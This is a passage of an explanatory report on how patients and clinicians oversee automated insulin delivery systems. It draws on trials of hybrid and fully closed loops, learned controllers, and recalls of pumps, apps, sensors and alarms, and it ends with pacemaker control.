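Eating sugar is therefore her strongest override, and a controller that delivers only insulin has no equivalent. Developers have built a version of the iLet that also delivers glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, but the main iLet trial tested the insulin-only version.

If the infusion set (the tubing and small cannula that carry insulin under the skin) comes loose or blocks, the user gets too little insulin. The user then has to replace the set and may need to inject insulin by hand.

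### The Control-IQ and iLet trials

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) tested the closed-loop system Control-IQ for six months in 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, at seven US university centres. They randomly assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and glucose sensor without it. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dl. It rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Control-IQ users also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dl, and nobody in either group had low glucose severe enough to need another person's help.

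The biggest improvement came when most patients were asleep. At 5 a.m., median time in range was 89% with Control-IQ and 62% without it. Glucose is easier to control at night because nobody is eating, and Control-IQ was designed to target lower glucose levels towards morning. Still, the researchers did not monitor patients remotely, so these gains did not depend on someone watching the doses.

Patients could not have overseen everything that went wrong. In March 2019, the researchers suspended the closed loop after a software error was found that could stop insulin for several hours or deliver a wrong dose when the pump restarted. The 33 affected patients ran their pumps without automation for up to four weeks, until they could install an update at home. The error caused no serious injuries, and the trial's one case of ketoacidosis was due to a failed infusion set. A patient might have noticed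 that her glucose was rising, but she could not have traced the cause to the software or known that other people were at risk.

Later trials support the main result. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found a gain in time in range of 11.75 percentage points, similar by day and night. It found no clear reduction in daytime lows, so the benefit comes mostly from less high glucose. Other systems typically produce similar gains. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites a 2025 analysis of 65 trials with 3,623 participants that found a gain of 11.74%.

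The iLet gives its user far less to do. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) describes how it needs only the user's body weight to start and calculates every dose itself. Users announce a meal as "usual for me", "more" or "less", and can raise or lower the glucose target by 10 mg/dl. They cannot change a dose or order an extra one.

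The trial lasted 13 weeks and included 326 people aged 6 to 79. The researchers assigned 219 to the iLet and 107 to their usual care with a glucose sensor. In the usual-care group, 30% already used a hybrid closed loop. Glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Time in range was 11 percentage points higher with the iLet than with usual care. The Control-IQ trial found the same gain, but the two trials' comparison groups were too different to rank the systems.

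Ten severe lows occurred in the iLet group and three in the smaller usual-care group, or 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 person-years. With so few events, the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.39), but the trial can't rule out a real increase. This uncertainty matters because iLet users can't reduce a dose they believe is too large.

Two children in the trial needed more insulin than the iLet's algorithms allowed. Their glucose stayed high for long periods at the maximum dose, and doctors prescribed injections of long-acting insulin to use alongside the device. The limit protected other users from an overdose, but only someone outside the loop could correct the shortfall it caused in these children.

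### Removing meal announcements

Several groups are now trying to remove the user's main remaining task, announcing meals. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, set up 73 adults on an open-source system and randomly assigned half to stop announcing meals for 12 weeks. Time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7. Stopping announcements may make no difference, or it may reduce time in range by up to an hour and a half a day.

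A small study of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm, which detects unannounced meals and doses for them, suggests that people who already manage their diabetes well lose more glucose control when they stop announcing meals. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026), a trade newsletter's account of a diabetes conference, reports that 14 adults used the algorithm in three ways for three weeks each. Time in range was 83% when they announced every meal, 74% when they announced none and 78% when they could choose. They had previously announced about four meals a day, and took about two meal doses a day when they could choose. They gave up some glucose control for less work, and it is reasonable to let patients make that trade themselves.

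The first fully closed loop for general sale reached the European market this year. A notified body approved CamDiab's algorithm, according to DISN UK's *World's first commercially available fully closed loop algorithm*, and Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* dates its CE mark to January 2026. CamDiab has made supervision optional. Users don't have to count carbohydrates or dose for meals, but, according to DISN UK's *CamAPS Liberty*, they can still enter a meal, give a manual dose, or make the controller more or less aggressive.

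Insulet wants to automate the clinic's work as well. According to MedTech Dive, Insulet's chief executive, Ashley McEvoy, defines a fully closed loop as one that needs no initial settings or later adjustments from clinicians. Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D* describes the company's trial in up to 350 adults, which follows one in 24 people with type 2 diabetes. If clinicians no longer choose the settings, they lose their best chance to adapt the device before it starts dosing, and more depends on the manufacturer's limits.

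### Learned controllers

Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to copy an existing insulin controller. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials by Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), reports that the training data covered about 4.5 million simulated days of model predictive control. The network learned to give the same doses with about a sixth of the computation, so that it could run on a small pump.

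Fifteen adults used each controller for 20 hours at a hotel, according to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). Time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the original controller. When the two controllers received identical inputs, their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. An hour of that difference would change the glucose of the woman in the earlier example by less than 2 mg/dl.

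A network trained to copy an engineered controller is easier to oversee than one trained directly on patients' records, because engineers can run the network and the controller on the same readings and look for disagreements. The comparison can still miss problems, since the network might behave differently from the controller during a rare illness or sensor fault that the simulations didn't include.

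The team later shrank the network to 11 kilobytes and tested it in six adults for a week as part of AIDANET, a fully closed loop. In a retrospective check, 99% of its small doses were within 0.032 units of the original controller's, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dl. At one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% would come to about three doses a day. A regulator should therefore ask how big the largest differences are and when they happen, as well as how often.

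Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System*, tested AIDANET at three sites. According to Close Concerns' account, 34 adults and adolescents trained with the system at a hotel for five days, then spent one week using it without meal doses and another using their usual hybrid system. Average glucose with AIDANET met the trial's standard of being no more than 10 mg/dl worse than with the usual system, and overnight control was better. The developers expect that users who still dose for meals will generally do better after eating than those who don't.

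AIDANET also adjusts its dosing to each user's recent results. This may improve treatment, but it makes supervision harder, because the same glucose reading can lead to a different dose next month. A patient would have to keep relearning what to expect from her pump.

Learned systems can also detect meals, but their mistakes are hard to reverse. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detected 83.3% of meals, taking 25.9 minutes on average. Of its detections, 16.6% were false. At those rates, someone who eats three meals a day could expect the network to miss one meal and falsely detect another about every two days. After a false detection, the pump may deliver insulin for food that nobody has eaten, and the user may have to eat to compensate.

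One trial in the review by Rodrigues and colleagues comes close to testing whether a human check helps. It compared two systems that detected exercise from a smartwatch. One adjusted insulin automatically, while the other first asked the user to confirm. Over 76 hours, time in range was 71.2% with the automatic system and 75.5% with the one that required confirmation, and low blood sugar was rare with both. Because the systems also used different control methods, the trial doesn't show that asking for confirmation helped, but it does suggest that asking doesn't necessarily make treatment worse.

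Rodrigues and colleagues included seven trials, covering both dose advisers and closed-loop systems. None reported more episodes of severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis with AI, but most were too short and small to detect rare harms. AI did not consistently outperform established technology or expert clinicians.

### What supervision costs patients

Many people stopped using Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial hybrid system in the United States, because it took too much work. *Closed-loop systems* reports that 33% of adults had stopped after 12 months and 30% of children after 6 months. They complained of sensor errors, frequent alarms and the finger-prick tests needed to calibrate the sensor. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that in one diverse group of adults, 31% never switched on the closed loop.

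People with higher average glucose also tended to use the first-generation algorithm less, although they had more to gain from it. Oversight that depends on constant attention can therefore exclude the patients who most need automation. Patients who stop using the system lose the controller's protection at night as well as its alarms during the day.

Later systems interrupt their users less. In *Glycemic outcomes of Advanced Hybrid Closed Loop system in children and adolescents*, Medtronic's newer 780G dropped out of automatic mode about once every two weeks per patient, a tenth of the earlier rate for the 670G. The 780G corrects high glucose by itself and waits longer before returning control to the user. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, found that 9,451 Control-IQ users kept automation running for a median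 of 94.2% of the time over a year. However, they included only people with at least a year of data, so the figure excludes anyone who abandoned the system earlier.

Even parents, who have strong reasons to respond to alarms, sometimes ignore them. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* cites an anonymous survey in which about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted leaving repeated glucose alarms unanswered. In another study, half of the former sensor users said they stopped because there were too many alarms.

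An alarm can also prompt the wrong response. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* points out that a user may eat after a low-glucose warning when the pump has already suspended insulin, and end up with high glucose. Each response is sensible on its own, but together they overcorrect. The alert should tell the user what the pump has already done and whether she still needs to eat.

Supervision becomes much less tiring when the system works well. In *Adolescents’ and their parents’ experiences of using a closed-loop system*, a mother describes checking her son's glucose graph at night without waking him. A 14-year-old girl in the same study sometimes slept through the first alarm but woke when it grew louder.

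### How often users overrule the controller, and whether it helps

Trials of closed loops usually report how long automation was running, which is a poor guide to how often users overruled it. The closest evidence comes from dose advisers, systems that recommend a meal dose for the patient to accept or change. In one trial reviewed by Rodrigues and colleagues, patients accepted 78.7% of the recommendations from an adviser that adapted to them and 93.5% of those from an ordinary calculator. They also made larger reductions to the adaptive adviser's doses than to the calculator's.

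The adaptive adviser did not improve time in range. Patients' caution may have cancelled out its benefits, or they may have been right to distrust some of its doses. In a hospital trial, doctors adopted 98.9% of an AI system's insulin recommendations, which could reflect good advice, automation bias or both. To judge how well people oversee a system, researchers would need to know both how many recommendations were accepted and which ones were wrong.

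Users of closed-loop systems often intervene because the controller has reached its limits. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that illness, fatty meals and puberty can raise insulin needs beyond what built-in limits allow. Users then give themselves extra insulin, at the risk of taking too much.

CamDiab's "Boost" function is a safer way to intervene. The user asks for more insulin, but the controller still calculates each dose and can cut back as glucose falls. "Ease Off" makes the controller less aggressive. In the trial behind *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, researchers gave 24 teenagers both functions but told them not to use either one routinely.

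Settings chosen in advance may matter more than individual overrides. *Therapy Settings Associated with Optimal Outcomes for t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Technology* (Messer and Breton, 2023) analysed data from 20,764 users and found that stronger insulin settings were associated with more time in the target glucose range. Messer worked for Tandem, which makes the system, and clinics may give stronger settings to people who are already doing well. But if the link is even partly causal, a clinic that reviews the settings can improve thousands of later doses without anyone having to intervene at the right moment.

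### Do fewer controls mean less oversight?

The argument for removing controls starts from the mistakes users make with them, such as forgetting meals and misjudging carbohydrates. The iLet trial shows that a system can improve average glucose without letting users calculate doses, and people with more education and people with less both benefited. If a control causes more errors than it corrects, removing it makes the system safer. Patients also spend less time and attention on dosing.

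The argument for keeping controls is that patients know things the sensor can't measure, such as that they are about to go running or have caught a stomach bug. The endocrinologist Rayhan Lal, who has type 1 diabetes, told the conference covered by Close Concerns that exercise remains the greatest challenge for full automation. Accelerometers may fail to capture how intense it is, and activity changes how strongly the body responds to insulin.

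Patients may also work around a device that lacks the control they need. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* covers iLet users who switch to insulin that is twice as strong. Because these users can't adjust the dose settings, it advises them to reset the device and enter half their real body weight. This works as an override by giving the controller false information, and a clinician who later reads the record without knowing about the switch could easily misunderstand it.

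The evidence supports removing routine dose calculations more strongly than it supports removing overrides. Several of these trials show that people can do well without counting carbohydrates, but none establishes that patients are safer when they cannot reduce or supplement a dose in unusual circumstances. CamDiab's approach is therefore more cautious, since its users can leave everything to the controller on most days and intervene when they have information it lacks. A better test would give everyone the same controller and randomly lock the manual functions for half of them.

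### Patients who build their own systems

Some patients have taken more control than any manufacturer offered them. Since 2013, people with diabetes and their families have shared open-source algorithms online and connected them to commercial pumps and sensors. According to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, about 1,500 people in 2019 used the three main systems, Loop, OpenAPS and AndroidAPS, none of which had regulatory approval. These users can oversee the design itself, because they can read the code, choose the limits and decide when to install an update.

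Do-it-yourself systems have produced good results. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021) followed 558 adults and children whose time in range rose from 67% to 73% in six months. The study had no comparison group, and its participants already had good glucose control when they started. But Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, report that a randomised crossover trial of AndroidAPS in 20 people produced results similar to those of commercial systems, with no safety concerns. They argue that people manage diabetes better when they have the power to make their own decisions.

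People willing to assemble a medical device from instructions on the internet are probably unusually motivated, so their success doesn't show that most patients want this much responsibility. They also lack an outside check. If a father sets the maximum dose on his daughter's system too high, no notified body will find the mistake before she uses it. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* notes that the FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes devices after a patient accidentally received an overdose.

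But user control and outside review can be combined. The FDA has since cleared Tidepool Loop, a commercial version of one of the home-built systems, and the 2026 trial of dosing without meal announcements used open-source software. In another trial, researchers locked the settings of an open-source system before giving it to teenagers, according to *Fully closed-loop systems*. A manufacturer could let experienced users see and change more than beginners, within limits it has tested.

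### Which of Article 14's abilities the patient has

If a company sold a learned insulin controller in the EU under the high-risk rules, the patient at home would do most of the oversight, whatever her legal status. The product and whether she is awake determine how many of Article 14's five abilities she has.

The patient can monitor her glucose well but the controller only in part. A rising glucose level may mean a blocked tube, a forgotten snack or a software error, and the screen may not show which. Testing for ketones, the acids that build up without insulin, can show that she needs urgent help. But in a survey covered by Close Concerns, 19% of 1,419 US adults who owned ketone testing kits were not confident that they could interpret the results.

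The patient is probably even less aware of automation bias. Parents in the interview study said they rarely worried about low blood sugar at night because they trusted the system to suspend insulin or sound an alarm. Their trust was mostly justified, which is why they might stop checking. A clinic could help by showing families real recordings in which the sensor was wrong and asking what they would do.

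Interpreting a dose is hard because commercial algorithms are private, and a neural network would make it harder. Lal also complained that companies often have better access to real-time data than the patients who produce it. The pump could still show the forecast, the active insulin and any limit it has reached, which is enough to check whether a dose makes sense.

The patient's ability to override the system varies most between products. With a typical hybrid system, she can give extra insulin or stop delivery, but with an iLet she can't change a dose. With either system she can eat sugar to raise her blood glucose, but she can't remove insulin that is already under her skin.

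The patient can also stop the controller, which is safe only if she still gets insulin. A hybrid system can return to a preprogrammed background rate and let her dose for meals by hand. The iLet in the 2022 trial had no way to give insulin manually, so anyone who stopped using it needed either another pump or a pen or syringe with a current dosing plan. The manufacturer of such a device should make that backup part of the prescription.

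She can't do any of these things while she sleeps unless an alarm wakes her. A child of six, the youngest age in the iLet trial, would need an adult for most of them even during the day.

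## Insulin system recalls: when alarms, apps and sensors fail

To supervise an insulin controller, a patient needs a sensor that reads correctly, an alarm that sounds, and a working pump screen or phone. Recalls between 2023 and 2026 show that each of these can fail. In some cases, equipment meant to help the patient monitor the system stopped the insulin. The controller's calculations were rarely the problem. The controllers involved may not count as AI under the AI Act, but a learned controller would need the same sensors, alarms and pumps.

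In the United States, a recall can mean removing a product or correcting it, for example with a software update. FDA calls the most serious recalls Class I, which is confusing because class I devices are the least risky.

### The app that drained the pump's battery

On 12 February 2024, Tandem released version 2.7 of t:connect, an iPhone app for viewing data from the t:slim X2 pump and controlling some of its functions. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* explains that the app could crash repeatedly, with the phone automatically relaunching it each time. The restarts caused excessive Bluetooth communication, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down.

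The FDA does not describe any dosing error by Control-IQ, the pump's controller. But the controller and its fallback mode both need a powered pump, so when the battery died, the user lost automatic doses, manual doses and background insulin all at once.

A user who was awake could have caught the problem by charging the pump at the first low-battery alert, but would have had little reason to suspect the phone. Overnight, a charge that had always lasted until morning might no longer be enough. By 15 April 2024, Tandem had received reports of 224 injuries and no deaths, with 85,863 devices affected. The pumps were built for closed-loop use, but the injuries came from a loss of insulin, and FDA does not say how many of the injured users had automation switched on.

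Tandem needed several attempts to fix the fault. In March, it told users to install version 2.7.1, but in August it acknowledged that some batteries were still draining and released version 2.8.2. On 9 October, according to FDA's recall database, it asked users to uninstall and reinstall that version. A pump could limit the harm from this kind of fault by blocking excessive communication from a phone, or by turning off Bluetooth when the battery is low to save power for insulin delivery.

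Phone controls can also fail. RecallCheck's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System*, a copy of an FDA record, describes an error in February 2023 that prevented people from controlling their insulin system through the phone app. The recall covered 11,016 users. Two years later, the FDA warned that some users had not received or heard phone alerts they thought they had set up. According to AONL (2025), an association of nurse leaders, some of these failures may have contributed to severe low glucose, ketoacidosis and death. A pump manufacturer can test its own alarm, but it has much less control over whether a user's phone is muted.

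### A missing decimal point

FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* explains that the Omnipod 5 app for Android phones ignored a decimal point if it was the first character a user typed when entering a dose. Someone who typed ".2" for 0.2 units would see 2 units, and ".20" could become 20.

In the earlier example, the woman's glucose falls by 50 mg/dl per unit of insulin and her background rate is 1 unit an hour. If she received 2 units instead of 0.2, the extra 1.8 units would eventually lower her glucose by 90 mg/dl. Her controller could make up the difference by withholding background insulin for almost two hours. If she received 20 units, it would need almost 20 hours, and she would need urgent treatment long before that.

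The closed loop did not cause this error, and the user could have caught it because the wrong dose appeared on both the calculator and a confirmation screen. Insulet reported only two injuries among 28,919 affected devices. Perhaps most users noticed the wrong number, or few left out the zero. A confirmation screen is a weak check in any case, because the person checking the dose is the one who typed it and already believes it is right.

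Insulet released a corrected version on 7 December 2023 and disabled the old one after 20 December. FDA later found a similar fault in the iPhone app, which could read 0.1 units as 1 unit under some regional settings. FDA also reports that the iPhone app could duplicate a digit if the user typed it while holding down on the entry field to magnify it, turning 2 units into 22.

A maximum dose limit would block 20 units but not 2, which is an ordinary amount for a meal. The app could catch more errors by comparing the entry with its own suggested dose. If it had suggested 0.5 units and the user appeared to change this to 2, it could prompt her to confirm that she wanted four times as much. This would add a tap whenever she had a good reason for a large change.

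### Silent alarms and false alarms

Dexcom's receivers, small handheld screens for its glucose sensors, could fail without the user knowing. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Glucose Receiver* (2025) attributes the problem to defective foam or an assembly error, either of which could make the speaker lose contact with the circuit board. The recall covered 602,445 receivers of that model worldwide, as well as some older models.

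MedTech Dive reports that the sensor still measured glucose, and the receiver still vibrated and displayed a warning. This might alert someone holding the receiver, but not someone asleep with it on the bedside table. Silence would also seem reassuring, since it normally means glucose is within the alarm limits.

FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* reports at least 56 injuries and no deaths, but not whether any of the injured people used a closed loop. A closed-loop user would have kept some protection, because the controller could still cut insulin as glucose fell. Dexcom replaced affected receivers and told users to test the speaker every time they charged the device. A speaker that passes can still fail later without warning, so the test helps but can't guarantee that the next alarm will sound.

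Tandem took almost the opposite approach in its t:slim X2 pump, which checks its own speaker. According to AdaptHealth's *Urgent medical device Correction Tandem Malfunction 16 speaker* (2025), a medical supplier's notice, the pump measures the current through the speaker and declares a malfunction if the current is out of range. A wiring problem made this malfunction more likely in some pumps, and Tandem Diabetes Care warned that the resulting error could stop insulin delivery.

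The smaller Tandem Mobi had a related fault. According to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, its software could wrongly detect a failure of the vibration motor. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app, so the user also lost the readings that would have shown the effect. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025, and a software update corrected the fault.

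A pump that can't warn its user is dangerous, but stopping insulin is also unsafe for someone with type 1 diabetes. If only the vibration motor fails, the pump could keep giving background insulin and use its speaker to signal that it needs replacing. For the t:slim X2, the *FDA MedWatch Notice* from AHCA/NCAL, an association of US care providers, relays advice to turn on phone notifications as a backup, although a phone app had drained the same pump's battery the year before.

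The most serious alarm fault of 2026 affects Tandem Mobi pumps. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a summary of the FDA's November notice, describes pumps that wrongly detect a blocked insulin flow, sound an alarm and suspend insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes treatment. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October.

Stopping the pump does little harm if the blockage is real, because the insulin isn't reaching the user anyway. But if the alarm is false, stopping the pump interrupts a working insulin supply, and the controller can't correct this while the pump is suspended. A user who is awake can restart treatment in a minute, although she can't easily tell that the alarm is false. If she sleeps through it, she may go without insulin until morning. After several false alarms, she may also respond more slowly to a real one.

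Tandem is removing some of these pumps and has sent new instructions to users of the others. A pump could also retry delivery by itself after a few minutes, but if the blockage were real, trapped insulin might then enter the body all at once.

### When the controller and the patient use the same sensor

Abbott's recall of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors is associated with seven deaths, more than any other recall described here. In November 2025, Abbott told customers that some of these sensors gave falsely low glucose readings. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries by 7 January 2026.

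FDA says the danger comes from decisions people may make when they believe the reading, such as eating unneeded carbohydrates or skipping insulin. It does not say that a closed loop caused any of the reported harm, or how many of the injured people used one. Some of the sensors may have been in closed loops, because FDA's instructions cover people whose sensor is connected to an insulin delivery device. Tandem Diabetes Care's announcement of a Canadian approval describes one such combination, in which the Libre 3 Plus sensor sends glucose readings to the pump every minute and the user sees the same data in a phone app.

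A short calculation shows why this arrangement can mislead both the controller and the patient. In the notation of IEC 60601-1-10, a sensor with a constant error *b* turns the patient's actual glucose *y* into the reading

$$f = y + b$$

The controller adjusts insulin until the reading reaches the target *w*. At that point *f* = *w*, so the actual glucose is

$$y = w - b$$

If the target is 110 mg/dl and the sensor reads 80 mg/dl too low, the controller would hold the patient's glucose at 110 + 80 = 190 mg/dl while her phone showed a steady 110. A real sensor's error would vary, and the controller would not hold glucose perfectly constant, but her glucose would still run too high.

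Falsely high sensor readings are more urgent than falsely low ones. If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high, the controller brings actual glucose down to 50 while the phone shows 110, and the low-glucose alarm doesn't sound. In 2024, the FDA announced a recall of Libre 3 sensors that gave falsely high readings, with two reported injuries.

FDA advises users to check with a blood glucose meter when the sensor reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations. This is good advice, but a closed loop can remove the mismatch by bringing the reading to the value the patient expects. Many people also have no symptoms when their glucose is dangerously low. The Libre 3 is intended to replace finger-prick tests for most treatment decisions, so its users may have lost the habit of doing the test that would reveal the error.

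Sometimes the controller misinterprets correct readings. FDA describes a defect in Control-IQ+, a newer version of Tandem's controller, that appeared after a gap in the sensor data. If glucose was above 255 mg/dl at the start or end of the gap, the software could misjudge the trend and deliver too much or too little insulin. A user checking the latest reading would have seen a correct number and no sign of the misjudged trend. Users could have avoided the error by turning automation off, but only if they had been told about the defect.

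### A leak that the controller tries to correct

An accurate sensor gives the patient a chance to catch faults elsewhere in the system. In March 2026, Insulet recalled some Omnipod 5 pods, the disposable pumps that users stick to their skin. According to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*, a small tear in the internal tubing could let insulin leak inside the pod. Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April.

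As glucose rises, the controller gives more insulin, some of which also leaks. Suppose a third of every dose is lost and the patient needs 1 unit an hour. The controller can compensate by commanding 1.5 units, so her glucose may look normal despite the leak. If the controller is limited to 3 units an hour, at most 2 reach her, so the leak becomes obvious only when she needs more than that, perhaps after dinner.

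The pod may sound an alarm if it detects fluid inside, or it may give no warning. If automatic insulin delivery stays at its maximum while glucose remains high, the user may get an alert telling her to investigate. According to FDA, this alert is triggered by high glucose and the limit on automatic delivery, and does not detect the leak directly. The user could still suspect a leak if her glucose doesn't fall after extra insulin. The remedy is to replace the pod with one from an unaffected batch.

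The Omnipod 5 is a closed-loop system, so automation may well have been running in many of these cases, but a leak would also harm someone in manual mode. In May, Insulet recalled more pods, including pods for systems that do not automate insulin delivery, because of tears just above the skin. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* lists 24 serious injuries. Users might notice wet skin or the smell of insulin, which are useful signs because they don't depend on the sensor, the controller or the phone.

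### What an independent check costs

A check is independent if the fault it is meant to find cannot also affect the check. A finger-prick test would qualify because it measures blood with a separate meter, but a second phone displaying the same Libre reading would not.

Testing by finger-prick twice a day, about 12 hours apart, would reveal a large constant error within half a day. But it would require 730 finger-pricks a year, and calibration tests were among the reasons people gave up the MiniMed 670G. Testing once after each new sensor has settled would take about 24 finger-pricks a year with sensors that last 15 days, but it would miss an error that develops in the second week.

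A second sensor could keep checking the first while the patient sleeps. It would roughly double the cost of sensors and take up another patch of skin, and two sensors from the same faulty batch might give the same wrong reading. If the readings differed, the controller would have no way to determine which was correct. Using the lower reading would guard against an overdose, but if one sensor read falsely low, its reading alone would determine the dose.

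Plausibility limits require no effort from the patient until they trigger an alert. However, software that only rejects sudden jumps cannot detect a sensor that always reads 80 mg/dl too low. To catch this error, the software could look for unusual insulin use, such as a day when the controller gave far less than normal although the patient ate her usual meals. Exercise can also reduce insulin needs, so the alert would sometimes be wrong and add to alarm fatigue.

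The most reasonable compromise is a finger-prick test for each new sensor and another whenever insulin use looks implausible. This will miss some errors, but it has patients test when they are most likely to find one.

### How these faults come to light, and what the reports leave out

One patient can rarely identify a design fault, because a flat battery could be due to a forgotten charge and a high reading after dinner could be due to a miscounted meal. The manufacturer can find the pattern by pooling complaints and linking them to a software version or production batch. Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023) describes reports from app users about the missing decimal point, and Insulet says it found the tears above the skin in 2026 through its ongoing product monitoring. This is also human oversight, but it usually begins after something has gone wrong for several people.

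The number of reports can change quickly. FOX 7 Austin's *Insulin devices recalled over leak risk, reports of 'serious adverse events'* gives 18 serious events for the first Omnipod 5 pod recall of 2026, compared with 476 by 17 April. Insulet had added more batches to the recall by then, and its letters may have led people to report earlier problems that they had not connected with a leak. The increase therefore doesn't show that injuries were becoming more frequent.

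An injury count also has to be divided by the number of sensors distributed in the same region to give a meaningful rate. About 3 million of the affected Abbott sensors went to the United States, according to Particle.news' *FDA Issues Early Alert on Certain FreeStyle Libre 3 Sensors*, a news aggregator's summary. Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries worldwide by 14 November 2025, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*. Dividing worldwide injuries by US sensors would wrongly give 245 injuries per million sensors. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* puts the number of US injuries at about 60, which works out to 20 per million, about a twelfth of that figure.

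Even the lower figure is hard to interpret. About half of those sensors were already used or expired, some sensors in a recalled batch may not be faulty, and one person can use about 24 a year. Many injuries may also go unreported, especially if the patient replaces the device and recovers at home.

The cause of an individual injury is often uncertain, because people with diabetes can have high or low glucose for many reasons. For example, MiniMed's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* describes a pump error that could occur during a software update. By 5 February 2026, the company had received 141 complaints, including one involving major harm, but could not confirm that the error had caused that harm. FDA's findings about the cause of a fault can also change until the recall ends.

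These reports are good evidence that a fault exists but poor evidence of how common it is. To tell whether one brand is safer than another, or whether closed loops injure people more often than manual pumps, researchers would also need to know how many days people used each system, with automation on and off. Manufacturers could supply much of this from the pumps' logs. For the false blockage alarms, they could count every time a pump suspended insulin and measure how long the user took to restart it, including users who never complained.

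## Pacemakers and implantable defibrillators

Pacemakers and implantable defibrillators act too fast for anyone to approve or cancel their individual decisions, so clinicians oversee them by choosing settings, reviewing recordings and responding to alerts from the patient's home. A large trial found that better settings can save lives. But this oversight failed for some patients with Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers, because a battery fault switched their devices to a backup mode that clinicians could not adjust.

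Pacemakers and implantable defibrillators mostly run on fixed rules and are probably not AI under the AI Act. Machine learning is more common in the software used alongside them. Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI, for example, filters false alerts from small implanted heart monitors, which record the heart's rhythm but do not treat it. None of the trials and recalls below involved a learned controller.

### How a pacemaker decides within a second

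The simplest pacemaker has one wire in a ventricle, one of the heart's two main pumping chambers. If the clinic sets a minimum rate of 60 beats a minute, the device starts a one-second timer after each beat. If the wire picks up a natural beat before the time runs out, the pacemaker withholds its pulse and restarts the timer. Otherwise it sends a pulse. It also ignores signals for a fraction of a second after each beat, so it doesn't count the same beat twice.

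The clinic can also set the sensitivity, meaning the smallest electrical signal that counts as a beat. A pacemaker that is not sensitive enough misses natural beats and sends pulses the heart doesn't need. One that is too sensitive may count chest muscle activity as heartbeats and withhold pulses. For a patient with no natural rhythm, withholding pulses is much more dangerous than sending unneeded ones.

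Many pacemakers have another wire in the atrium, an upper chamber, and time each ventricular pulse to follow an atrial beat. This can create an unintended loop. If a ventricular beat travels backwards into the atrium, the device may detect it as a new atrial beat and pace the ventricle again, and the cycle can repeat at a high rate.

*When the Pacemaker Goes Rogue* (Grogg, Kozhuharov et al., 2026) describes a 78-year-old man who fainted while driving and crashed. His defibrillator, which also paced his heart, showed signs of this runaway rhythm. But the setting that records such episodes was off, so his doctors could not tell when they happened, how long they lasted or how fast his heart beat. Without that record, it is hard to be certain that the device caused the crash.

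Many pacemakers detect exertion with a motion sensor, which closes the loop only loosely because pacing the heart faster doesn't change how much the patient is moving. The sensor therefore can't show whether the new rate suits the body. Closed-loop stimulation instead measures electrical impedance inside the heart, which varies as the muscle contracts. The pacing rate affects the contractions, so the measurement partly reflects the effect of the pacing.

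*Closed loop stimulation reduces the incidence of atrial high-rate episodes* compared the two approaches over three years in randomised patients with a faulty natural pacemaker. Those with closed-loop stimulation had fewer bursts of fast atrial rhythm lasting six minutes or more. Strokes, hospital stays for heart failure and deaths were uncommon and did not differ between the groups. Six patients reported palpitations with closed-loop stimulation. Clinicians resolved this in three by changing the maximum rate or the strength of the response, and in the other three by turning rate adaptation off. The controller had no means of detecting the problem, so correcting it depended on patients noticing it and a clinic changing the settings.

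### How a defibrillator decides to shock

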